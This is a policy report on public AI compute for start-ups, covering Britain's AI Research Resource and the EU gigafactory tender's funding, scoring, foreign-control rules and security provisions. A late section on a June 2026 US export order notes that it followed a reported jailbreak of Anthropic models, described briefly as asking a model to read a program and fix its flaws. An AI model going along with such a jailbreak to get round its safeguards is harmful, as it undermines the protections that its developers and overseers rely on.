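Universities have been the heaviest users of AIRR, with 414 projects at 43 institutions, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), which summarises an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics for BIST. The consultants found that capacity was sufficient during the period they studied, but saw early signs that it was now limiting demand, particularly because of the awards through Sovereign AI.

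The evaluation was otherwise very positive. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the great majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of gaining access. These answers came only from users, and unsuccessful applicants might have judged the effort differently.

Another consultancy, Technopolis, gave BIST an estimate of national demand for compute. Salmon reports its figures as 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lower figure seems very high for one country, since it is equivalent to almost four million H100s running continuously, more than five times the capacity of the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of.

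Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. That can't mean 15 per cent of the same 33 billion hours, which would be about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The estimate more likely reflects the firm's survey, which probably over-represented existing users of national facilities. Sovereign AI's application figures are a better guide to the shortage, because each application came from a company that wanted time on these particular machines.

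### Zenith and the machines to come

AIRR's Cambridge machine was originally Dawn, which had supported over 350 projects by January 2026. That month, in DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), the government announced a £36 million upgrade. The result, Zenith, launched in June with about six times Dawn's performance, and in October UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Rapid Access route.

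Zenith, in Cambridge, uses AMD's MI355X chips instead of Nvidia's. Rapid Access offers 20,000 hours on either machine, and an MI355X can perform roughly two and a half times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so in theory the award provides more computing on Zenith. A company whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would lose some of that advantage while its engineers adapted the code. A small team would have little time to do that and finish its project within three months.

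The government wants AIRR to be at least twenty times larger by 2030 and has committed over £1 billion to this, according to DSIT (2026). Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents.

The main addition will be a £750 million machine due to go live in 2030. Hazell reports that £400 million of this is for specialised chips, including £150 million for a promise to buy new chips designed for inference (running models after training). The promise is meant to help British chip designers by guaranteeing them a customer. A large part of the budget may therefore go on hardware that is of little use for training, so the machine may not train models more than three times as fast as Isambard-AI, even though its budget is more than three times as large.

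The government was still looking for a site for the machine in July 2026. Isambard-AI went from contract to full operation in 21 months, so 2030 is achievable, but until then companies will mostly have to share what exists now. Another £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will succeed ARCHER2 and is not part of AIRR.

### The change of department

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Its work went to BIST, the Cabinet Office and the culture department. BIST and UKRI now jointly make the final decisions on open access awards. Responsibility for the Sovereign AI fund is split between BIST and the Cabinet Office, and the AI Security Institute has moved to the Cabinet Office.

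Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned that officials leave when governments reorganise them at random. Some in the industry expected the changes to take up six months. Downing Street replied that moving the work into a business department puts technology at the centre of economic growth.

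Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, saw an advantage in the new arrangement. He told ITPro that having the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet could speed up decisions on infrastructure, but he too warned against delay (*AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*).

So far the reorganisation does not seem to have interrupted access to the existing machines. UKRI, which handles the applications, remains in place. The open access call closed on schedule in July, and UKRI added Zenith to Rapid Access in October. The £750 million machine is more exposed to disruption, because ministers still have to choose a site, sign contracts and protect its budget for four years.

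### Disputes over who should get the hours

The most direct criticism of Sovereign AI is about how it chooses companies. Critics on the start-up news site 150sec complained that outsiders had little insight into its decisions at launch and could hardly hold it to account. One of them also noted that six of the first seven companies it backed were in London, but thought access to supercomputers could help start-ups more than money alone.

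The government replies, correctly, that the first six awards followed an open competition with stated criteria, but it has not published the scores or explained why the other applicants lost. Some secrecy is necessary because applications contain commercial plans. The fund could still publish the number of applications, awards and GPU-hours by region and field without revealing anything sensitive. This would show whether the concentration in London reflects the fund's preferences or where the applicants are.

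People also disagree about whether companies that keep their models secret should have the same claim on public machines as those that release them. *Capability, control and growth*, by the consultancy Public First, proposed preferential access for British developers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued that this would cost the government little because the machines already exist. But demand far exceeds supply, so each hour given to an open-source project is unavailable to other applicants.

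*Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Narayan announced funding for open-source developers' access to computing. These developers need less security from a shared machine because they intend to give their weights away. A company such as Cosine, whose customers pay for a model that stays inside their own buildings, depends on both its allocation of hours and the host preventing anyone from copying its weights.

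## The EU gigafactory tender: size, money and the public share

The AI Factories and AIRR give out time on machines that public bodies have paid for. The EU wants private consortia to build and run the AI gigafactories, which would be much larger, and public bodies will then buy some of the computing time. No gigafactory exists yet, and the first bids are due on 30 December 2026.

### From InvestAI to the tender

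European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, at the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They were part of InvestAI, an initiative to raise up to €200 billion of European investment in AI, according to Evertiq's *Second wave of AI factories set to drive EU-wide innovation* (2025). The original plan was a €20 billion fund for up to five sites, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to Canarias7's *Gigafactorías, la nueva generación de infraestructuras europeas para desarrollar la IA* (2025).

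The Commission then asked companies whether they wanted to build one. By June 2025 it had 76 proposals from 16 member states and expected to open the official call that November, according to Diari Més' *Móra la Nova compite con más de una setentena de proyectos*. Later reports give the number as 77. These were informal expressions of interest, so they are weak evidence of how many companies would put up the money.

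The legal framework, Regulation 2026/150, followed on 16 January 2026. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation allowed the EU and the participating countries to support a gigafactory either by contributing directly to the investment or by guaranteeing to buy computing time. The tender uses the purchase guarantee.

EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026. The Commission had already raised the maximum number of sites from five to seven because so many groups were interested, according to Swissinfo's *La Comisión Europea abre la convocatoria para crear hasta siete gigafactorías*. But Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that public funding had halved, from €20 billion to at most €10 billion of EU and national money. If the two sums cover the same kinds of funding, average public funding per site fell from €4 billion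 to about €1.4 billion.

The deadline, originally 12 November for all bids, has moved three times. In October the Commission changed it to 3 December, and sources told the news agency Europa Press that nobody had yet submitted a bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because a consortium has little reason to submit a multi-billion-euro bid three weeks early.

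On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The same notice, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), told bidders for both sizes to re-enter their drafts and bids for technical reasons. At the end of November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to the Spanish legal news site El Derecho. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, which looks ambitious for the medium-sized sites.

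### Who is bidding

Spain has made the most details public. According to Swissinfo, the Spanish government will own 47.99 per cent of the consortium and the Catalan government 1 per cent. The telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS and Santander bank will have 15.67 per cent each, and the AI company Multiverse Computing 4 per cent. The consortium is seeking one of the large sites and would split the gigafactory between Móra la Nova in Catalonia and San Fernando de Henares near Madrid. The government plans to invest €720 million in the project and has authorised another €300 million for services through EuroHPC JU.

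Germany has several possible bidders but probably no joint bid. In October Deutsche Telekom, the retail group Schwarz and the construction company Hochtief were each considering a separate bid, according to newmoney's *Handelsblatt*, a Greek summary of German reporting. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* reported in early December that Hochtief had since lost two partners, Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos. Deutsche Telekom is prepared to invest €1 billion in a site of more than 100 megawatts, preferably in Bavaria. But TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion* reports that the company will go ahead only if the financing is reliable and the project can pay for itself.

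Separate bids are risky because a site cannot win without firm funding from its host country, and a government may fund only the highest-ranked bid on its territory. If the German government does that, a strong German bid could fail only because another ranked higher.

For the Czech bid, the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace (CRA) wants to extend a data centre it is building near Prague. Its partner Bull would have the servers made in the Czech city of Pardubice. Lupa.cz reports that Multiverse Computing and the German firm Polarise together want tens of megawatts of the site's capacity. Multiverse is also a shareholder in the Spanish bid.

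British and American companies can join a consortium, but an EU-controlled company or public body must lead it.

### Medium and large sites

The tender has two lots, one for each size of site. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum sizes and the EU's contribution for two phases of construction.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
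| Minimum in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

In its first phase, a medium site would be only slightly larger than JUPITER. A gigafactory can span several locations or countries, as long as one location has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents by the second phase.

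Consortia can build more than the minimum, which improves their score but brings no extra EU money. Half of the final score depends on the quality of the bid, a quarter on price, and a quarter on scale and services. A large-site bidder that promises 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 200,000 in phase 2 scores 10 points out of 100 more than one that offers the minimum.

These numbers are much larger than the number of chips consortia would have to buy. EuroHPC JU converts chips into H100-equivalents with its own index, which combines memory speed with arithmetic speed at several levels of precision. (Epoch AI's conversion uses only 8-bit speed where possible.) Under the EuroHPC index, each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system counts as 7.26 H100s. A large site could therefore meet its phase 1 minimum with about 5,500 of these chips and its phase 2 minimum with about 13,800, whereas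 the 2025 plan described more than 100,000 advanced chips per site.

The index also favours new chips by giving 22.5 per cent of its weight to 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 scores zero. Developers use 4-bit arithmetic mostly to run finished models, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents could train a model at different speeds.

### What the EU will pay, and when

EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The consortium must pay for construction and running costs. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks, their cooling and basic software, but not the building or electricity. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

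The 17 per cent cap could reduce what some bidders receive. To get the full €200 million in phase 1, a large site needs at least €1.18 billion of computing equipment. A site with only the minimum 5,500 Vera Rubin chips would reach that total only if each chip, including its share of the network and storage, cost more than €210,000, which is probably well above the real price. A bidder that wants the full amount may therefore have to build more than the minimum, unless EuroHPC JU also counts equipment planned for phase 2.

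The full €1 billion for both phases would require €5.9 billion of computing equipment, more than EuroHPC JU's estimate for an entire site.

Only the first phase has firm funding. The EU has committed up to €1 billion from its current budget, and the participating countries must match that amount. The other €4 billion depends on the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, which the EU has not yet adopted. That money also depends on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC JU and on each consortium meeting its obligations in the first phase. Even so, bidders must present a binding plan for the second phase.

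A consortium that signed its contract on 1 July 2027 would have at most 18 months to build the first phase, so the site would have to open by the start of 2029. Public payments begin when the site passes a technical audit and opens, and continue for five years. The second phase starts when new EU money becomes available, and the consortium then has up to 12 months to finish it.

### Buying time on someone else's site

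The public bodies act as an anchor customer, a large buyer whose long-term purchase makes a data centre financially viable. The purchase does not give them ownership of the site or the chips. A consortium can show banks a five-year public contract as evidence of future income.

This arrangement protects taxpayers if a consortium never finishes its site, because payments start only when the site opens. But when the five years end, the public bodies are left with no machine and may have to buy again at the market price. Spain is an exception, since its government will be both a customer and a shareholder.

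Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have joined EuroHPC JU in the purchase, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Countries in the scheme that do not host a site can buy computing time at a site in another country.

EuroHPC JU is buying a package of services, which it divides into three layers:

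- Layer 1 is direct access to the hardware, with software that schedules jobs and manages users. It suits expert teams that bring their own programs.
- Layer 2 adds a managed platform with ready-made programming environments and tools for tracking experiments. It is meant for scientists and AI developers who do not want to run the infrastructure themselves.
- Layer 3 provides finished models and AI services, along with tools for checking compliance with the EU AI Act. It is mainly for public administrations and smaller companies with no AI developers.

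A company training its own model needs layer 1 or 2. In the first contract, these two layers together get half the public time on a medium site and 60 per cent on a large one, and layer 3 gets the rest. The buyers can shift the split by up to 10 per cent at first and change it freely in later contracts. Layer 1 costs the public buyers as much as layer 2, so they save no money when an expert team does without the managed tools.

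The specifications also require consortia to provide a "single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a very large model, and to give it priority. But this applies only "on a best-efforts basis" and "to the extent possible". One of the public buyers must make the request, and the two sides must agree on the arrangements. A start-up therefore could not demand an allocation, and a consortium whose chips were all in use by paying customers could reasonably say that none were available.

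### How much computing the money buys

A large site's first phase should bring in at least €400 million of public purchases, half from the EU and half from participating countries, unless the 17 per cent cap reduces it. Over five years, that is €80 million a year. If an hour on one H100-equivalent costs €2, this buys 40 million hours a year, enough to run about 4,600 H100-equivalents continuously. That is roughly 11 per cent of the site's minimum size in phase 1, so the consortium has to find other customers for nearly 90 per cent of that capacity.

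The €2 price is an assumption, and market prices suggest how far off it could be. In August 2026 an H100 cost close to $3 an hour to rent and the newer B200 between $5.50 and $5.80, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the data company Silicon Data. Customers who rent by the hour without a long commitment pay more. The cloud company Nebius has charged them $4.50 for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

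The closest match to a five-year public purchase is a quote from a provider in China of 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour for 128 H100 units over five years, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The provider had not yet closed the deal, and Chinese prices may not apply in Europe.

The table converts these prices at $1.15 and 8 yuan to the euro, and divides each newer chip's price by its score on EuroHPC JU's index.

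| Price used | Cost per H100-equivalent hour | H100-equivalents running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| B200, August market price | €1.54 | 5,900 |
| H100, five-year quote in China | €1.82 | 5,000 |
| Assumed price | €2.00 | 4,600 |
| H100, August market price | €2.61 | 3,500 |
| B300, Nebius hourly price | €2.74 | 3,300 |
| H100, Nebius hourly price | €3.91 | 2,300 |

The assumed price is fairly realistic. A large public buyer should get closer to the five-year quote than to Nebius's hourly prices, and the tender asks for the usual discounts for long contracts. But the public buyers are also paying for managed services. In the invented examples EuroHPC JU uses to explain its scoring, layer 3 costs 40 to 50 per cent more than layer 2. If layer 2 cost €2 an hour and layer 3 cost €2.80, the same money would buy about 34 million hours.

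Rental prices have also been rising, though two reports on the same data give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January 2026 of 35 per cent for the H100 and 120 per cent for the B200, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 and 111 per cent. If bidders expect prices to keep rising, they will ask for more than today's prices.

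Higher rents could also affect phase 2. EuroHPC JU's formula ties 80 per cent of the phase 2 price to indexes of inflation and cloud computing prices. If cloud prices rose by half and inflation were zero, the formula would raise the price by 40 per cent. Yet EuroHPC JU promises in the same document that the price for a given amount of computing will not go up in phase 2. Bidders need to know which provision takes precedence.

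The share for companies that train models is smaller still. At €2 an hour, layers 1 and 2 would get 24 million of the 40 million GPU-hours a year on a large site, equivalent to about 2,700 H100s running continuously. Companies might get more than that on JUPITER, about 31 million GPU-hours a year. The firm public money for all seven sites, €2 billion over five years, would buy about 200 million GPU-hours a year at that price. That is equivalent to roughly 22,800 H100s, slightly fewer than the number of GPUs JUPITER already has.

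### What start-ups can expect

EuroHPC JU has promised that the gigafactories will serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, with "a particular focus on start-ups, scale-ups and SMEs". *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) also says they will be open to users living or based in any country that participates in EuroHPC. Britain participates, although it is not among the 18 joint buyers.

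EuroHPC JU does not appear to have published how a start-up would apply for public time, how large an award could be, or whether it would be free. It has not said how it will divide the hours between start-ups, scientists and public administrations. The tender is a contract with the builders, so these rules could well come later, and there is time to write them before the first site opens.

The allocation rules matter a great deal because so few awards are available. Half of the 24 million training hours on a large site would be enough to give start-ups 24 awards of 500,000 hours a year, but they might get only a handful if scientists had priority.

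National governments will buy at least half of the public time, so free access could also raise the state-aid problem that already affects national shares of the AI Factories.

Instead of waiting for the public share, a start-up with enough money can buy computing time directly from a consortium, as Multiverse and Polarise plan to do in Prague. It would then pay a commercial price and have to negotiate an undivided allocation for large training runs.

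### Disputes over demand, money and speed

Critics question whether Europe has enough customers for seven such sites. Open Future describes the scheme as using public money as guaranteed demand. Possible bidders have been cautious, which supports these doubts. Deutsche Telekom has not committed, and Vodafone and Ionos have pulled out of Hochtief's bid, though neither has said why.

But demand for AI chips is strong. Deutsche Telekom opened a commercial AI data centre in Munich in February 2026, and customers had booked all of its capacity within seven months, according to Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026). The company is spending almost €250 million to expand it, and its head of business customers says demand would fill six or seven more floors. The rise in rental prices over the year also suggests strong demand.

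The Munich site has a capacity of 12 megawatts, which will grow to 20. The seven gigafactories would need about 930 megawatts for computing if each met its phase 2 minimum. A full data centre in Munich therefore shows demand for only a few per cent of this capacity. The gigafactories may also have to compete with each other and with American cloud companies for customers. A consortium that signs up a few very large customers before it builds would have a much better case than one that relies on general demand.

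The second criticism is that there is too little public money. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that the EU has committed only about €1 billion and that the chips will still be American. Even with matching national funds, the committed money covers only 6 to 7 per cent of the cost of seven sites, based on EuroHPC JU's estimate. SpaceX says it has secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, more than the €30 billion of public and private money expected for the whole European programme.

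The Commission argues that public money should attract private money rather than replace it, and expects up to €10 billion of public purchases to bring in at least €20 billion of private investment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calls computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which should help the consortia get chips, but in doing so it accepts the dependence that Stan criticises.

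The private €20 billion is still a forecast. Investors have to decide based on the firm €2 billion, because the other €8 billion may arrive late or not at all. If the next EU budget cuts that €8 billion, some sites might never grow beyond their first phase.

Bidders have complained about the slow pace. Jan Kavalírek, who works on CRA's bid, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay did not look very professional, and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. EuroHPC JU's reasons for the extensions are sensible, since a site without national money cannot win and a rushed bid is more likely to fail. But governments had known about the plan since February 2025, so they could have started their budget procedures earlier.

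The first gigafactories will probably open in late 2028 or early 2029, almost four years after von der Leyen's announcement. Deutsche Telekom opened its much smaller Munich site about three months after announcing it. A start-up that wants to train a model in 2027 or 2028 will need an AI Factory or a commercial cloud provider.

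## Foreign control, user screening and cybersecurity in the gigafactory tender

Private companies will run the gigafactories, so a start-up that trains a model on one has to trust the operator with its weights. In the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU accepts that companies and governments will bring their most sensitive work only if they are certain that they will keep control of their data and models, beyond the reach of foreign law. Most of the clauses meant to provide that certainty concern foreign control, and the specifications give much less detail on protection against theft.

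### Who may control a consortium

Each consortium needs a coordinator to lead the project and make its decisions. The coordinator must be legally based in the EU and controlled by EU companies, public bodies or citizens. To judge control, EU officials trace shareholdings up to the final owners and also consider veto rights, board seats, and commercial or financial ties that might give an outsider decisive influence. A European company that relied heavily on loans from an American cloud provider could therefore fail the control test.

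The rules for other members are looser. EuroHPC JU's FAQ quotes the EU regulation behind the gigafactories, which calls for limits on outside companies whose participation would harm the EU's security or autonomy. But the tender admits companies from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, because the EU market may not supply everything a gigafactory needs.

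The hosting entity, the company that hosts and operates the site, must be established in a member state, but the specifications set no ownership test for it, so the German subsidiary of an American company could apparently qualify. Such a bid might score badly, because the bidder has to show that foreign law cannot reach the site, and American courts can order a parent company to hand over data its subsidiaries hold. A tenant should still check who owns the hosting entity as well as the coordinator, since the hosting entity's staff may be the ones with administrator access.

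KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, had asked in March for a stricter rule, under which EuroHPC JU would assess whether non-European cloud companies would make a site dependent on them and exclude any consortium in which such companies held a dominant position. The coordinator rule partly meets this request because no American cloud company can lead a bid, but one could still be a site's largest customer.

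### Staff, data and logs

The operator must do its critical work inside the EU. This includes running the hardware and cloud software, maintenance, data handling, disaster recovery and managing administrators' access. Only qualified staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity may do this work, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to a company established outside the EU.

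These rules limit the number of organisations that can access a tenant's weights. But the specifications define staff broadly to include agency workers, freelancers and employees temporarily transferred from a non-EU company in the same group. An engineer from an American parent company could therefore work on the machines as one of the operator's own staff. Staff need professional qualifications that meet international standards, but the specifications do not appear to require background checks, which would do more to stop a dishonest insider.

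Data from the site's core activities must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. This includes logs, metadata and telemetry, the automatic reports that equipment sends about its own condition. These records can reveal, for example, how many chips a training run uses and how often it fails. Hardware makers often collect telemetry for support, but a strict reading of the requirement would bar them from sending it to servers in the United States.

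One data clause protects data from court orders, security demands and export restrictions by "ineligible" foreign countries. Read literally, it does not cover the United States, because companies from OECD members are eligible to take part in the tender. Other clauses require protection from any non-EU law that reaches into Europe, and EuroHPC JU probably intends this broader meaning. A tenant would be wise to have it written into its contract.

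### Screening and the Public Governance Body

The operator must screen everyone who asks for access. If an agreement with a company from outside the EU might harm the EU's interests, autonomy or security, the operator also needs prior approval from the Public Governance Body. This body has one member from the Commission and one from each national authority buying computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), June slides that gave a non-binding preview of the tender.

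Major changes to a site's finances, ownership or purpose need the same body's approval. It could therefore block a foreign investor from taking over the operator, which matters to a tenant that keeps its model on the site for years. It also monitors who uses the site and how the operator screens them, and may suggest improvements.

Between June and July, EuroHPC JU relaxed the rule on who could use the gigafactories. The slides limited access to users from "like-minded countries", meaning those whose companies could join a bid. The final specifications describe the gigafactories as "open to a global user base", so applicants from other countries now face screening instead of a ban. British start-ups would have qualified under either version. The UK is a third country, but an ordinary British AI company seems unlikely to need EuroHPC JU's approval.

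Screening makes it less likely that a hostile company will rent the chips next to those running a start-up's model. It does little against stolen logins, which intruders used to enter European supercomputers in 2020, because an intruder with a valid account looks like a customer who has already passed screening. For protection against stolen logins, the start-up depends on the operator's login system and on how well the operator separates customers from one another.

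### The exception for anchor customers

The tender lets a consortium sign up both public bodies and large private buyers, including global cloud companies, as anchor customers. These buyers may run their own share of the capacity and sell services from it to their users, and EuroHPC JU exempts those services from the sovereignty conditions. Whether the conditions protect a start-up therefore depends on which company it rents from, even if the chips are in the same building.

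| Condition | Renting from the operator | Renting from a private anchor customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the EU under EU law | Required | Not guaranteed |
| The operator's own staff run the service | Required | The anchor customer may run it |
| Screening of users | Required | Required |
| Protection from leaks in the underlying facility | The operator's duty | The operator's duty |
| Care of data within the rented share | Depends on the contract | The anchor customer's duty |

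The commercial case for the exception is strong. At the prices assumed earlier, public purchases fill only about a tenth of a large site's first phase. Bidders must also show evidence of other customers, such as letters of intent or advance contracts. Open Future points out that these customers need not be European. It also cites a Commission study that found data-centre companies often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because this earns back their investment faster. A bank would probably lend more readily against a long contract with one of those companies than against expected demand from hundreds of start-ups.

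Open Future objects that the customers large enough to make a gigafactory viable are likely to include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European AI will need computing on this scale. It argues that the EU, by building in advance, is steering European developers towards the kind of AI that needs it.

The first objection is more serious for a start-up. If a cloud company takes most of a site, smaller customers will have less capacity available and less influence over the operator. EuroHPC JU wants bidders to have a "time-bound" plan for serving a broader range of European customers, but the specifications do not appear to limit how much of a site one foreign company may take. A limit that fell over the five years of public payments would have kept most of the commercial benefit.

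User screening may also be hard to enforce on an anchor customer's share. The operator's duty extends "without exception" to the final users of services sold by a cloud company. A cloud company may have millions of these users and good commercial reasons not to identify them, so the operator may have to rely on the company's own checks.

### How much security counts in the award

EuroHPC JU scores cybersecurity, user support and trustworthiness together as one item worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical part makes up 40 per cent of the quality score, and quality makes up half of the final result, so the item counts for 6 per cent of the quality score and 3 per cent of the final result.

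A bid needs at least 9 of the 15 points to stay in the competition, so two passing bids can differ by at most 6 points on this item, or 1.2 points out of 100 in the final score. The table gives the same calculation for other items.

| Item | Share of final score | Largest possible gap between two passing bids |
|---|---|---|
| Price of public computing time | 25% | No minimum score |
| Number of H100-equivalents | 12.5% | 10 points |
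| Strategic autonomy and European technology | 6% | 2.5 points |
| User support, cybersecurity and trustworthiness | 3% | 1.2 points |
| Energy efficiency | 2% | 1 point |
| Supply-chain security | 1.6% | 0.8 points |

If one consortium earns full marks for support and security and a rival only just passes, the rival can make up the whole difference by bidding a price about 5 per cent lower, provided its price is the lowest in the competition. On a large site, it could instead add 7,200 H100-equivalents (about 1,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips) to its first phase.

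EuroHPC JU rejects any bid below the minimum score, which provides some protection. But cybersecurity has no separate minimum, so a bidder with excellent user support could pass with mediocre defences. Some security measures also earn points elsewhere. For example, an 8-point item on the project's overall quality includes safeguards against data leaks. Even so, a consortium has a much stronger incentive to build a larger or cheaper site than a better-protected one.

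The assessors do look for several measures that would help a company protect its weights:

- ISO 27001 certification, or a dated plan to obtain it
- end-to-end encryption where appropriate, and logs that show any tampering
- confidential computing
- separate areas for sensitive work, with their own logins, keys and monitoring, and possibly no outside connection
- a plan to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break

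The specifications describe ISO 27001 as a minimum. Most other security measures earn bidders points, so each consortium can largely decide how ambitious to be, and sites may differ widely in what they offer. Confidential computing is part of RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), but the specifications do not name a class of attacker that a site must withstand.

Assessors also reward fast outside connections, of around 5 to 10 terabits a second from the first day. At 5 terabits a second, a thief using the whole connection could copy a 200-gigabyte model in about a third of a second. Customers need fast connections to bring in training data, but an operator could still limit how much data each project sends out. The specifications do not include such a limit among the measures they reward.

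Work that could have military uses or that concerns critical infrastructure must have stronger protection, including tighter physical security and compliance with NIS2. The minimum requirements do not cover formally classified data, so a consortium can win without a site fit for state secrets, and a government that wanted to train on them would have to make separate arrangements. It is unclear whether an ordinary commercial model counts as sensitive work, so a start-up with valuable model weights should specifically ask for the stronger protection and for dedicated nodes.

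### What a tenant could enforce

A bidder accepts EuroHPC JU's model framework contract and service level agreement by submitting a bid. These documents set the terms between the operator and the public buyers. The consortium is fully liable to EuroHPC JU for performing the contract, and each member of a joint bid is liable for the whole contract. A start-up using public computing time is not a party to the contract, so it might not be able to claim compensation if someone stole its model.

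EuroHPC JU's June summary of the framework contract covers payments, the location of data and the use of chips. EU law governs the contract, supplemented by the law of the host country, and the EU's courts settle disputes. The summary includes no compensation for tenants, no right for them to audit the site and no deadline for telling them about a break-in. The site must pass a technical audit before it opens and another after its expansion, but a site that passes its opening audit could still have poor security three years later.

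The public buyers may resell the computing time or pass it on to others, so a start-up could have an agreement with a national authority, which has its own agreement with the operator. The start-up should make sure that at least one of these agreements requires someone to tell it promptly if model weights are stolen, not only if personal data leaks. It should also ask to see the results of security audits and check whether liability is capped, since a cap like Isambard-AI's £1,000 would be of little use to a company that had spent millions on a model.

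### The US export order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that led it to switch off its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that it took effect immediately. Anthropic's other models remained available.

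The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

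On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

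If a gigafactory had been open that month, a start-up that had trained its own model there would have kept both the model and its access to the chips, because the order concerned two American models and the company that owned them. This is a benefit of having a European model on a European site.

The ready-made services in layer 3, which take up to half of the public computing time at first, may include commercial models from any country. A company that used Fable 5 through the gigafactory would have lost access to it like everyone else, because an operator cannot keep offering a model that its American owner has to withdraw. Running the model on chips in Spain or Germany would not have helped, since the order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were.

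The ownership rules would matter more if the United States ordered a cloud company to cut off foreign customers. An American company would have to comply immediately, as Anthropic did. A European operator with no American parent would not be under the same direct obligation, so its tenants could probably keep working. A start-up renting from an American anchor customer on the same site could lose access the same day. An 18-day interruption would take up a fifth of a 90-day contract.

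### If a similar order covered chips

A European operator would still depend on American hardware. Every chip in EuroHPC JU's table of performance scores comes from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The Commission has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and bidders earn credit for securing their own. These letters may help a consortium get a place in the queue for chips, and having several suppliers is useful if one runs short. But the US government could require any of these companies to get a licence before shipping chips.

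The effect of an order would depend on what it covered and how long it lasted. A ban on new chips would do the most damage before a site opened or while it was expanding. A consortium has up to 18 months to build its first phase, so it could probably absorb an 18-day delay. A year-long ban might leave it with an empty building and no public payments. The second phase is more exposed because the consortium will buy most of that phase's chips years from now, under a US policy that nobody can predict.

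Chips already installed would normally keep working if the order covered only repairs and spare parts. A typical chip runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, as noted earlier, so a site with 5,500 chips would have roughly 535 failures a year. Many failures need only a restart. Even if every failure destroyed a chip and the operator had no spares, the site would lose about 26 chips in 18 days and about a tenth of its capacity in a year. New chips may fail more often, but a short order on repairs would hardly affect training.

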